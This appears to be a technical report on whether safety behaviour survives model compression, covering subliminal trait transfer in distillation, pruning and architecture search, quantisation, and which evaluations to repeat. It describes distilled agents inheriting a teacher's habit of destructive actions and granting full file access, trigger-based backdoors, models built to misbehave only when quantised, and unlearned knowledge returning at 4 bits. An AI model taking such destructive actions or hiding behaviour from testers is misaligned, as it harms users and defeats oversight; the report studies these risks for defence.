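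Hidden transfer can also distort the test scores that developers publish. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, the researchers trained a teacher model on the practice questions for a science exam and had it write lists of numbers. A search of these lists for exam questions would have found none, but a small Qwen student trained on them improved its exam score from 50.0% to 56.3%. The score of a student trained on an ordinary teacher's lists fell to 47.4%.

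### Destructive habits in agents

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether a dangerous habit can pass between agents. They trained a teacher model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 150 tasks that called for a destructive action, such as deleting an account. The teacher then wrote plans for harmless tasks, such as reading files and producing reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns for words like "delete", "remove" and "wipe", and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest.

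The test consisted of 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. In each task, the student could destroy something or choose a reversible action such as archiving it. In one version, the student only wrote a plan. In the other, it had up to eight turns, its actions took effect, and it could look up information first. Dang and colleagues also trained control students on plans from two harmless teachers. A "reversible" teacher had learned the same 150 tasks with every destructive tool replaced by a reversible one, and a "random" teacher had learned unrelated harmless tasks.

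| Model | Destructive first choice, plan only | Destructive first choice, several turns | Episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of random teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of reversible teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of destructive teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The plan-only rise of 34.3 points overstates the hidden transfer, because the control students became more destructive too. All the students had learned to write short plans that called for immediate action. When they could investigate first, the controls' first choices were almost as they had been in the original model, but the destructive teacher's student still made destructive first choices 20.0 points more often than the reversible teacher's student.

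The results varied widely between training runs. In the plan-only test, three runs of the same recipe gave rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. An AI auditor reread the 1,200 filtered plans and found only one more to remove. The average rate afterwards was 41.8%, no lower than before.

It is less certain that the student picked up the habit through the same mechanism as in the owl experiment. The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's plans but almost none of the controls', so the selection of remaining tasks may itself have taught the student something. Dang and colleagues raise this possibility and could not identify how the habit was transmitted. Larger models also became more destructive when the filter kept most of the plans, but they were compared with the original models in the plan-only test, where distillation in general accounts for part of any increase.

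Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to be destructive mainly when a trigger phrase appeared, and its students showed no sign of this conditional behaviour. But the teacher had learned the rule only partly, so the result is weak evidence that conditional behaviour does not transfer. Dubiński and colleagues trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Their students, trained on number lists, answered in French for 23.5% of these prompts and none of the others. The refusal trigger in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* could also pass to students trained to match the teacher's probabilities, and one such student refused 85.5% of prompts containing the trigger.

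### A DeepSeek student without DeepSeek's censorship

In July 2026 CTGT, a San Francisco company that sells distilled models, reported a case in which censorship did not transfer from teacher to student. CTGT's chief executive, Cyril Gorlla, writes in the forum post *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it* that the company had used DeepSeek V4 Flash as a teacher for finance tasks and then measured whether its censorship had passed to the students. According to Semafor, the DeepSeek model refuses politically sensitive questions or gives answers more favourable to China. The main student was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and the training data covered only finance.

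CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts to separate censorship about China from a general reluctance to discuss sensitive subjects. One pair matched China's Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four AI judges scored the replies from 0 to 100, and their scores agreed closely with 96 human scores. On the main political pairs, DeepSeek's scores for China and for other countries differed by 45.45 points. Every student's result was within 1 point of its result before distillation.

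This is useful evidence about one common use of distillation, but it is too narrow to offer much general reassurance. The teacher and student had different starting weights, so theory predicts little subliminal transfer. The training sets were also far smaller than the 10,000 examples typically used in the owl experiments. A critic in the same discussion quotes CTGT's write-up as listing 176 examples for on-policy training and 181 for supervised training. CTGT has a commercial interest in showing that distillation is safe, although Semafor reports that the models CTGT sells do not use Chinese ones. CTGT has published its prompts, scoring rules and code, so others can check the result.

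*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) reports the opposite outcome. Conmy trained a Llama model on a Qwen model's answers to about 20,000 general prompts, after removing the handful that touched on sensitive Chinese subjects. The student then denied about 35% of documented facts on such subjects, compared with 1% before this training. It had previously only been pre-trained, so it had no established habits as an assistant, and its training data was far broader than CTGT's. Conmy notes that answers about politics in general may have passed on the trait. If so, the cause would be ordinary generalisation from related text, which can occur between model families.

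Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* suggests that replacing training answers can work better than deleting them. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash, before its usual fine-tuning, on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the student picked up a habit of doubting that the year was 2026. Removing every prompt whose answers mentioned a date had almost no effect, but the habit disappeared when the researchers kept those prompts and replaced the answers with ones from another model. Google DeepMind thinks subliminal learning is an unlikely cause, because these two models also had different starting weights.

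### Testing both teacher and student

Inspecting the training data is therefore not enough. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a teacher that grew more cheerful over the course of a conversation. Its student picked up this quirk from training on single replies, which cannot show a change over a conversation, so even a perfect reviewer would have found nothing in the data to remove.

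Dang and colleagues recommend testing how both teacher and student behave in ambiguous situations. Testing the teacher can reveal a trait before anyone spends money on distillation, and testing the student shows whether it picked up the trait. In their experiments, students almost always obeyed when the instructions forbade deletion, so a test of obedience to clear rules would have missed the habit. The training runs also differed so much that a good result for one student is weak evidence about another from the same recipe.

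Testers should use both the system prompt the student was trained with and the one customers will use. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student named the wolf as its favourite animal 97.9% of the time with its training prompt and 0.9% of the time with a different one. Testers should also vary their questions, because Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but brought up the teacher's animal in stories and everyday advice.

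Traits that nobody has thought to test for are the hardest to catch. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) warns that checking a student only for the teacher's known trait can miss effects on other traits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* proposes a search that does not require testers to guess the trait first. The teacher writes several different datasets, and testers fine-tune the same starting model on each. They then look for a change in the weights that all the resulting students share.

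## What do pruning and architecture search change?

Pruning and architecture search change a network's structure as well as its weights. Pruning removes parts that seem to contribute little. In architecture search, which is more general, a program decides which parts to keep, shrink, replace or remove. The resulting models usually keep most of the original's benchmark scores. Researchers know much less about whether they still refuse the requests the original refused, because the main papers on language models produced by architecture search don't report testing this.

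### The parts of an architecture search

Every architecture search has three parts.

- The search space is the set of structures the program may consider. It might allow the program to keep each layer, halve it or skip it. For a model with 80 layers, that already gives 3⁸⁰ designs, or about 10³⁸.
- The search procedure determines which designs the program looks at. It can pick them at random, make small changes to the best ones so far, or solve an optimisation problem.
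- The scoring method estimates how good a design would be. Training every candidate fully would give the most reliable score, but nobody can afford this for large models, so developers use cheaper estimates.

The earliest searches designed networks from scratch. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained 12,800 small image classifiers to find a good one. Later methods avoided most of this work by training one large network that contained all the candidates and shared its weights among them. But *Jet-Nemotron* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers have rarely applied search to large language models, because pre-training them costs too much.

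The alternative is to alter a trained model. The survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several methods that use a trained model's behaviour to decide which of its attention layers to keep. The altered model keeps most of the original's knowledge, so it needs relatively little further training. NVIDIA's Puzzle method used fewer than 50 billion tokens to alter a model originally trained on more than 15 trillion.

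### How Puzzle works

*Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) uses a five-step method to search for alternative versions of Llama 3.1 70B, a chat model with 80 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The search considers six options for the attention part and nine for the feed-forward part, including shrinking the part, replacing it with a single matrix multiplication, or removing it. This gives 54 combinations per layer and about 10¹³⁸ possible models.

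1. Train the replacement parts. Each one receives the same input as the part it would replace and learns to imitate its output. The training minimises the mean squared difference between the two outputs, divided by the mean square of the original's output. A result of 0 is perfect imitation, and 1 is no better than leaving the part out.
2. Measure how much time and memory each part needs on the chip that will run the model.
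3. Score each part by putting it into the otherwise unchanged original and calculating the KL divergence from the original's predictions.
4. Choose one option for every layer, so that the total score is as low as possible within fixed limits on memory and speed. Standard optimisation software does this in seconds.
5. Distil the original into the assembled model to repair it, because the parts have never worked together.

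The fourth step explains why the resulting models are irregular. Suppose two layers take 10 milliseconds each, or 6 at half size, and the limit for both together is 12. Halving both adds 0.08 to the score, 0.03 for one layer and 0.05 for the other. Skipping the first layer adds only 0.04 and leaves enough time to keep the second whole, so the software skips the first. In the real model, it kept most of the computation in layers 16 to 42 and cut heavily before and after them.

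Adding up the scores assumes that each replacement does the same damage whatever the other replacements are, which is only roughly true. Each part was trained using the original model's intermediate results, but in the finished model it receives the output of other imperfect parts. On MMLU, the original model scored 81.66, the assembled model 78.39 and the repaired model 80.20.

The finished model, Nemotron-51B, generated text up to 2.17 times as fast as the original and kept 98.4% of its accuracy on average. It did worst at summarising news articles, where it kept 93.4%. In a blind comparison, human annotators rated the two models about equally. The repair used only texts of up to 8,000 tokens, and the model performed worse on inputs longer than 64,000 tokens.

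Once the library of parts exists, a developer can produce a different design for another chip without training new parts. One original model can therefore have many compressed versions, each missing different pieces, and testing one version provides little evidence about the others.

### Jet-Nemotron and newer searches

Jet-Nemotron's search focuses on attention. In full attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the KV cache grows with the text. Linear attention condenses the earlier text into a fixed-size summary. This saves memory but makes exact details harder to recover, so a good design keeps full attention in a few layers.

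To find those layers, Gu and colleagues added a linear path beside the full one in every layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. They froze the feed-forward parts, trained the network on random mixtures of the two paths, and used an automated search to choose where to keep full attention. Then they compared several kinds of linear attention, designed a new one and tuned its dimensions. The final model has full attention in two layers and attention limited to recent tokens in two more. At 64,000 tokens, its cache took 154 MB instead of 1,792 MB, and it generated text 12 times as fast. Its MMLU score rose from 59.5 to 60.8, but it had trained on 400 billion more tokens, so the gain may not come from the new structure.

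Puzzle's standard score measures how much a replacement changes the model's predictions on ordinary text, whereas Jet-Nemotron's search uses results on chosen tasks. Gu and colleagues found that the layers most important for MMLU were not necessarily important for retrieving facts from a text. Refusals may also depend on different layers. If so, a search guided by MMLU and retrieval could remove a layer needed for refusals without lowering the model's scores on either task.

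Newer methods combine architecture search with the training that repairs a pruned model. *Nemotron Elastic* (2025) and its successor, *Star Elastic* (Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues, 2026), rank a model's parts by importance and train smaller models inside the large one, each using only the top-ranked parts. *Star Elastic* puts models with 30, 23 and 12 billion weights in a single file. An operator can extract any of them without further training, or use one size for reasoning and another for the final answer. With three sizes for each stage, one file allows nine configurations, and the separate 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit files together allow 27. The gap in scores between sizes varies by task. The smallest model scored 10 points below the largest on a mathematics competition (78.5 against 88.5) and 14.7 points below it on hard science questions (57.4 against 72.1).

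NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) applies the approach to a current model. The developers trained the weights to match the original's predictions while also training a small network to choose the number and width of the experts in each layer. They penalised designs that missed the target size by more than 5%. This cut the model from 120 to 74 billion weights and took about 8,200 GPU-hours. They then trained the model further for images, chat and agent tasks, and rounded the experts to about 2 bits per weight. The last row of the table shows how well the model avoids giving false answers to questions it can't answer correctly.

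| Test | Original | 74 billion weights, 16 bits | 74 billion weights, mostly 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard science questions | 90.8 | 88.8 | 86.4 |
| Work in a computer terminal | 61.9 | 53.9 | 51.0 |
| Factual questions, correct answers | 26.0 | 21.8 | 16.9 |
| Factual questions, avoiding false answers | 69.2 | 56.1 | 61.3 |

The final model kept 95% of the original's science score but only 65% of its factual knowledge score. The smaller 16-bit model also gave false answers more often, although the table can't show whether the search or the later training caused this.

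Changes like these are taking less compute to make. *DASH* (2026) presents an attention-layout search that takes minutes on a single GPU. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026) applies Puzzle to OpenAI's open model. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) trims the full-attention layers of finished models such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 without any training.

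### Why the best candidate looks better than it is

A search selects the candidate with the highest score, and a high score is partly luck. Suppose 1,000 candidates would each score exactly 70 on an infinitely long test, but the real test adds random error with a standard deviation of one point to each score. Any one candidate has only a 0.07% chance of scoring above 73.2, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is about 50%. The top score averages about 73.2, so the winner looks, on average, about 3.2 points better than it is and will score about 70 on new questions.

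The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. It averages 1.5 times the standard deviation of the error for 10 candidates, 2.5 times for 100, 3.2 times for 1,000 and 4.9 times for a million. It shrinks if all the candidates answer the same questions, because an unusually easy test raises every score without affecting the ranking.

Real candidates also differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of one point too, the best of 1,000 will appear 4.6 points above average, and half of that lead will be luck. The search has still found a better model, but the model's score overstates the improvement.

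In the last step of Jet-Nemotron's design, Gu and colleagues compared nine settings for the attention layers, whose retrieval scores ranged from 67.6 to 70.6. Chance could explain that range, because nine equally good candidates would spread over about 3 points on average if each score had a standard error of one point. The mathematics scores are more convincing, because they tended to rise with the number of weights. Retrieval tasks and MMLU guided the placement of the layers and also appear in the final results, so the final scores on them are somewhat inflated unless the search used separate questions.

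Puzzle's main results are less exposed to this problem, because the search used KL divergence on ordinary text rather than the benchmarks. In a separate experiment, Bercovich and colleagues scored replacement parts for an 8-billion-weight model on half of the subjects in MMLU. The resulting model's accuracy on the other half was 66.24%, compared with 64.94% for the design chosen by KL divergence. Selection does not explain this gain, because the search had not used those subjects. But the model scored lower on a conversation benchmark, with 7.57 out of 10 compared with 8.06.

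That result is a warning for safety testing because the search may sacrifice a behaviour it never measured for a small gain elsewhere, even though selection doesn't inflate that behaviour's score.

### Early doubts about search

Researchers once had good reason to doubt that architecture search worked. In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that random search did at least as well as a leading method on two standard tests, and that many papers left out details needed to reproduce their results. A year later, Antoine Yang, Pedro Esperança and Fabio Carlucci compared eight methods on five image datasets. Many barely beat the average randomly chosen design, and tricks used in the final training affected accuracy more than the design did.

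Some recent papers address these objections directly. Bercovich and colleagues compared Puzzle's design with one assembled at random from the same trained parts, with the same speed requirement and the same 10 billion tokens of repair training. The random design scored 66.0 on MMLU, while Puzzle's scored 79.7. A simpler procedure that picked parts one layer at a time scored 70.7 before repair, against 78.4 for Puzzle's optimiser. The early studies probably got different results because their search spaces contained mostly good designs, whereas Puzzle's includes many that perform very badly. However, the comparison gives only one score for a random design, so it doesn't show how much such designs vary.

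*Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) compares methods for choosing which layers keep full attention, including simple regular spacing, while holding the model, data and training steps fixed. The early critics found this kind of control missing.

### What the search papers test for safety

None of the four main papers (*Puzzle*, *Jet-Nemotron*, *Star Elastic* and *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt*) reports a refusal rate, a test with disguised harmful requests or a test of social bias among its main results. The closest results are from TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and from Bolt's measure of false answers. Nemotron-51B scored 58.63 on TruthfulQA and the model it was made from scored 59.86, but the test does not measure whether either model would help someone build a weapon.

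Jet-Nemotron is easier to excuse, because it started from a model without chat training, which had few refusals to lose. Puzzle started from a chat model trained to refuse harmful requests, but its replacement parts and later repair used a mixture of code, Wikipedia, books, news and other text, in which such requests are presumably rare. One of the paper's experiments suggests why this matters, because abilities that the text rarely exercised suffered more. When Bercovich and colleagues used only literary books for every step before repair, the model kept 95.5% of the MMLU score that the broader mixture gave, but only 91.7% of the score on the science and mathematics questions.

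Training after architecture search can change a model's behaviour again. A model related to Nemotron-51B scored 65.8 on a chat benchmark after the search and 82.1 after a short round of preference training, well above the original model's 71.7. A refusal test therefore has to use the final model.

Developers could include refusals in Puzzle's scoring step, which can use any measure they can calculate. They would then need a separate set of harmful requests for the final test, because the refusal rate would otherwise be inflated, like any score used for selection.

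### How pruning affects refusals

Studies of simpler structural changes do measure refusals. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) pruned LLaVA-1.6-13B, a model that answers questions about images, using a common method, Wanda. It scores each weight by multiplying the weight's size by the typical size of its input, then removes the weights with the lowest scores. A weight of 0.5 with an input of 0.1 scores 0.05, while a weight of 0.1 with an input of 2 scores 0.2, so Wanda would remove the larger weight first.

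The test gave the model 420 harmful requests, some in the text and some in the image. An AI judge sorted the replies into coherent refusals, incoherent text and compliance. The figures in the table are percentages.

| Version | Coherent refusal | Incoherent | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0 | 0.0 | 61.0 |
| 10% of weights removed | 37.0 | 1.4 | 61.6 |
| 20% removed | 35.6 | 2.1 | 62.3 |
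| 30% removed | 31.7 | 3.8 | 64.4 |
| 50% removed | 22.0 | 22.0 | 56.1 |
| 4-bit quantisation | 33.9 | 1.9 | 64.2 |

Elluru and colleagues describe a sharp transition between 30% and 50% pruning. Coherence changed most sharply, with incoherent replies rising from 3.8% to 22.0%. Refusals kept falling, but only slightly faster than between 20% and 30%. The study has no results between 30% and 50%, so it can't show where in that range the model broke down.

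Removing half the weights left the model often unable to produce a sensible reply, and the share of refusals among its coherent replies fell from 39% to 28%. Compliance with harmful requests also fell, from 61.0% to 56.1%, so a tester who counted only harmful replies would wrongly conclude that pruning had made the model safer.

Quantisation to 4 bits saved more memory than removing half the weights and kept far more of the refusals. But its advantage over 30% pruning was only about nine requests out of 420, which could easily be chance. The study measured safety on only one model, which complied with most harmful requests even before compression, so the figures may not carry over to a model with stronger safety training.

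Sparing the parts of a model most closely linked to refusals doesn't look like an easy way to preserve its refusals during pruning. Elluru and colleagues identified 30 such parts and pruned half the weights in those alone. The model still refused 32.5% of the requests, almost exactly the average when random sets of parts were pruned (32.6%). Refusals seem to depend on many parts together, so testers can't use a list of the parts a developer left unpruned to infer that refusals survived.

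Pruning does more damage when nothing replaces the parts it removes. When Bercovich and colleagues allowed their optimiser only to delete parts of Llama 3.1 70B, the model scored 75.4 on MMLU before repair, compared with 78.4 when the optimiser could also use trained replacements.

### Early exit

A model can also save time by skipping its last layers, a technique called early exit. The weights stay the same, but later parts of the model receive intermediate results that did not occur in training.

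In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) tested LLaVA-1.5, which uses a 24-layer image encoder to turn a picture into a form that its language model can use. The language model normally receives the output of the encoder's second-to-last layer. The researchers gave it the output of other layers instead, and paired harmless pictures with harmful written requests.

The whole language model still ran in the study, and only its representation of the picture changed. This makes the result more surprising, because the picture had nothing to do with the harmful request. TechRadar's coverage of the study, *Researchers find a way to address the problem of AI forgetting*, obscures this set-up by describing a change to the model's exit layer, which sounds as if the model had stopped writing its answer early.

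The table shows the percentage of replies to 100 test prompts (ten requests, each with ten pictures) that were harmful, before and after a repair. The last column shows the percentage of ordinary questions about pictures that the unrepaired model answered correctly.

| Exit layers | Harmful replies before repair | Harmful replies after repair | Correct answers about pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 75.4 | 45.2 | 24.8 |
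| 9–16 | 70.0 | 47.5 | 47.3 |
| 17–24 | 48.5 | 21.3 | 74.1 |

The earliest exits did the most harm, but few developers would use them because they also left the model unable to answer most questions about pictures. The late exits matter more in practice. How much harm they add is hard to tell, because Bachu and colleagues show the rate for the normal layer only in a plot, and the table averages over eight layers at a time.

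The repair used reinforcement learning with the altered exit in place, so the language model learned to refuse while receiving the unfamiliar input. This barely changed accuracy on ordinary questions. In the paper's tests on three sets of harmful requests, the retrained model still gave harmful replies an average of 10.5%, 38.0% and 42.4% of the time, although TechRadar reports that it consistently refused to give unsafe answers. The method also trains the model for particular exit layers, so a developer who moves the exit again can't assume that the protection still holds.

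## Which evaluations must be repeated after compression?

Developers rarely repeat every test on a compressed model, and often they don't need to. The case for reusing the original's results is strongest for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. Compression rarely adds ability, so a danger that testers have ruled out in the original is ruled out in the copy too. This reasoning holds fairly well for what a model can do in one attempt. It doesn't hold for refusals and habits, and it can fail if the copy is cheap enough to run that attackers can make more attempts, or if the developer had tried to remove dangerous knowledge from the original.

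### The case for inheriting results

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes how the company tests for abilities that could cause severe harm, includes a version of this argument as a rule. The framework sets a "High" threshold, above which a model needs strong safeguards before release. According to a footnote, if a model is below this threshold, versions that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantises from it will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to think their abilities have increased significantly.

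For quantisation, the evidence mostly supports the rule, since rounding usually reduces ability slightly and the occasional gains are small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI also runs its tests for dangerous abilities on a version of the model that almost never refuses, so a quantised copy that refuses less than the original can't reveal an ability that refusals had hidden from the testers.

The rule is safest when the original is far below the threshold. If the original solves 5% of the test tasks and the threshold is 50%, rounding won't close the gap. If it solves 48%, a small gain could put the copy over the threshold, and the footnote doesn't distinguish between the two cases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does say, however, that the company builds in safety margins. It also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and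 prompts may reveal more later. If later testing does reveal more, every copy that inherited the old result also needs a new assessment.

The argument is weaker for distilled students, because a student also has abilities from its own starting model. One student in Shang and colleagues' experiments, for example, already had hazardous biology knowledge. OpenAI's framework covers distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but a developer may have to test the student to discover such an increase.

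The footnote may also matter less for OpenAI's newest models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said in August that its upcoming system Astra may have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity, which is above High, and that it was rewriting the framework. The developer of a model above High should assume that a compressed copy has the same dangerous ability and check that the safeguards still work on it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Union's code has lighter rules for models that count as "similarly safe or safer".

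Refusals need separate tests because changes in them don't reliably track changes in capability. Kaya found nothing that predicted which 4-bit models' refusals would change, and recommends testing each model against its original. Agents can also behave differently after compression, even when their scores stay the same. A malicious developer can also make a model that passes its tests at full precision but misbehaves once quantised.

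### More attempts for the same money

Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task in 10% of attempts, and an attacker can afford ten attempts. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A compressed copy succeeds in only 8% of attempts but costs a quarter as much to run, so the attacker can afford 40 attempts and the chance rises to 1 − 0.92⁴⁰, or 96%. With ten attempts, the copy's chance would be only 57%, so it is less capable than the original but more dangerous on the same budget.

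More generally, let *p* be the original's success rate and *r* the number of attempts with the copy that cost as much as one with the original. The copy is the better choice for an attacker if its own success rate is above

1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*r*).

When *p* is 10% and *r* is 4, this is 2.6%, so the copy could lose nearly three-quarters of the original's success rate and still be as useful to the attacker.

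Some builds achieve less than a fourfold saving. NVIDIA's 4-bit version of Nemotron 3.5 Super produced text 2.43 times as fast as the 16-bit version, which would allow about 24 attempts and an 86% chance of success. But if a copy is small enough to run on a computer the attacker already owns, each extra attempt may cost almost nothing.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. If the copy always solves the same 8% of tasks and never solves the rest, 40 attempts are no better than one. The calculation also assumes that the attacker can recognise success. Someone attacking software can often run each attempt and see whether it works, but checking instructions for a biological weapon could take laboratory work each time, so extra attempts would help much less.

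Evidence from cybersecurity suggests the effect is real, at least for ordinary models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that success on its cyber tasks rose steadily with the number of tokens allowed per task. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models attacked two simulated networks, and their progress rose with the logarithm of the computing budget without levelling off. If compressed models follow the same pattern, four times as many tokens for the same money would give about 60% of the improvement from a tenfold increase.

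AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. It would make sense to set a compressed model's budget in money, at that model's price, instead of fixing the number of attempts. A developer that expects to release cheaper compressed copies could also test the original once with several times the budget an attacker is likely to have. Evaluators could then apply that result to the copies with more confidence.

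### Knowledge that returns at 4 bits

Unlearning means training a finished model further to try to remove particular knowledge, such as private data, copyrighted text or facts useful for making weapons. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that 4-bit rounding can largely undo it. Models unlearned with methods that also protect general usefulness kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. The 8-bit versions behaved much like the full-precision models.

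In one test, the researchers measured how closely a model could reproduce the text of the Harry Potter novels. It scored 99.8 before unlearning and 13.0 afterwards, but 75.6 once they had quantised the unlearned model to 4 bits. Testing for this knowledge only at full precision would therefore have given a misleading result for the quantised model, even though quantisation had not made it generally more capable.

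Later work confirms the problem. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that, with standard unlearning methods, more than 99.9% of weights had the same 4-bit value before and after unlearning, so rounding erased most of the change. *DurableUn* (2026) tested seven methods and found that 8-bit rounding restored none of the removed material. At 4 bits, the material returned in the models that had actually lost it, while their general ability hardly changed. The method that had removed the most also had the highest relative recovery, with accuracy rising to 18.9 times its level after unlearning. The recovery was still small in absolute terms, from 0.008 to about 0.15.

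It is less clear how often dangerous knowledge returns, because most of these experiments used news, novels or facts about people. Zhang and colleagues tested RMU, a method designed to remove hazardous knowledge, on Harry Potter text, and much of the text came back at 4 bits. However, their RMU model had lost nearly all ability to write fluently before they quantised it, so the result is weak evidence about a well-tuned version. *KUDA* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for its own method, which cut Zephyr-7B's score on hazardous biology questions from 63.8% to 29.9%, where guessing would give 25%. The effect largely survived at 8 and 4 bits.

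Other recent unlearning methods also lose less of their effect when the model is compressed. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) measured how well a model answered questions about news articles it should have forgotten. Rounding to 4 bits raised its score by 9.4 points to 28.8, still below the 35.4 scored by a 4-bit model that had never trained on those articles. The method in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) gave similar results at full precision and at 4 bits. But *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) finds that 4-bit rounding generally weakens unlearning compared with 8-bit. A developer that relies on unlearning should therefore test for the removed knowledge in every build below 8 bits.

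### Which tests to repeat

The closest thing to official guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The paper advises evaluators to record which provider served the model and any known serving details. It also advises them to check on a small sample that scores are broadly in line with published ones, because quantisation, software bugs or a wrong chat template can degrade a model.

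This check could catch a badly damaged build, but the guidance mainly covers tests of ability. It leaves out tests of safeguards, agents and behavioural tendencies, although results on all of these can change while ability scores stay the same. It also does not cover which tests an evaluator with few resources should prioritise.

The table suggests which evaluations to repeat after compression. "Repeat in full" means testing the compressed model as if it were new. "Compare" means running it and the original on the same prompts, with an equivalence margin fixed in advance. "Inherit" means relying on the original's result after a quick check that the compressed model works. Where an entry names a source, that source recommends the test or has a rule about it. Everything else is an inference from the experiments described so far.

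| Test | Quantised build | Distilled student | Pruned or searched network | Changed serving settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Inherit at 8 bits, where losses are usually tiny. Compare at 4 bits or fewer. | Repeat in full, because the student has its own weights. | Compare on questions the search did not use, because selection inflates scores. | Compare a sample with published scores, as the International Network advises. |
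| Long inputs and languages | Compare. Some losses are far larger than the average. | Repeat in full. The training text may not have covered them. | Compare. Repair training may use only short texts. | Compare. Hosts may round the cache or limit the input length. |
| Refusals and over-refusal | Compare every build, as Kaya recommends for 4 bits. | Repeat in full. Safeguards often fail to transfer. | Repeat in full. The main search papers report no refusal rates. | Compare. Cache rounding alone can remove most refusals. |
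| Open-ended bias | Compare in several languages. Ferrara recommends retesting. | Repeat in full. Distilled models gave more stereotyped replies. | Compare. There is little evidence either way. | Compare at the users' temperature. There is little evidence here too. |
| Dangerous capabilities | Inherit if the original was far below the threshold on a large budget and had no unlearning. Otherwise compare. OpenAI's rule is looser. | Repeat in full, because the starting model and later training can add ability. OpenAI's rule ordinarily requires no extra measures. | Inherit on the same conditions if only repair training followed. Otherwise repeat in full. | Inherit, unless attempts become cheaper or the model can reason for longer. Then compare. |
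| Agent behaviour | Compare, and count failed tool calls as well as the score. | Repeat in full. Dang and colleagues recommend testing teacher and student. | Compare. Terminal work suffered in one recent model. | Compare. A wrong chat template can disrupt tool calls. |
| Calibration of monitors and filters | Compare on replies from both builds. | Repeat in full, because the student may write differently. | Compare. Repeat in full for monitors that read internal activity. | Inherit for filters that read only requests. Compare for those that read replies. |

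Most entries in the column for students are "repeat in full" because a student has no single original for comparison. Filtering the training data doesn't remove the need for agent tests. In the part of their study with real terminal commands, Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to give every user full access to files. They replaced these settings with restrictive ones throughout the student's training text, but the student still gave every user full access in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0% for the original model.

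If a developer makes several changes, each needs its own comparison. A model that is distilled and then rounded to 4 bits should first go through the full tests for distilled models. The 4-bit version can then be compared with the 16-bit distilled model, which is a fairer test of rounding than a comparison with the teacher.

Monitors and filters are programs, often AI models themselves, that flag or block harmful requests and replies. Developers calibrate them by choosing the score that triggers a flag or block. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of the original model's harmless replies but 2% of the compressed model's, a service that sends a million harmless replies a day will have 10,000 more false alarms daily. Compression is more likely to break monitors that read a model's internal activity, because pruning could remove the layer they read. If the developer compresses the monitor itself, its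 catch rate and false-alarm rate also need to be compared with the original monitor's.

### A worked case

Suppose an online shop runs a customer service assistant on an open model with 30 billion weights. The assistant works in English and Turkish, and it can look up orders and issue refunds. The shop wants to replace the 16-bit version of the model with a 4-bit one. All the figures below are invented.

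The shop first records the exact model, number format, cache format, software, chat template and temperature. It then changes only the weights, so the other settings can't explain any difference in results. The service always picks the most probable token, so one reply per prompt is enough. According to the developer's report, the original model scored far below every danger threshold, with a test budget much larger than needed to account for the 4-bit build's lower running cost. The developer also did not use unlearning. The shop therefore reuses the developer's results for dangerous capabilities instead of repeating those tests.

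The shop then sets a margin of 3 points for each of the other tests. In a pilot on separate prompts, the refusal label changed for about 12% of requests. By the corrected formula given earlier, the test needs 0.12 × ((1.645 + 1.282) / 0.03)², or about 1,140 prompts, to give an unchanged build an 80% chance of passing. The shop uses 1,200. Kaya's margin of 5 points would need only about 410 but would let through a larger rise in harmful replies.

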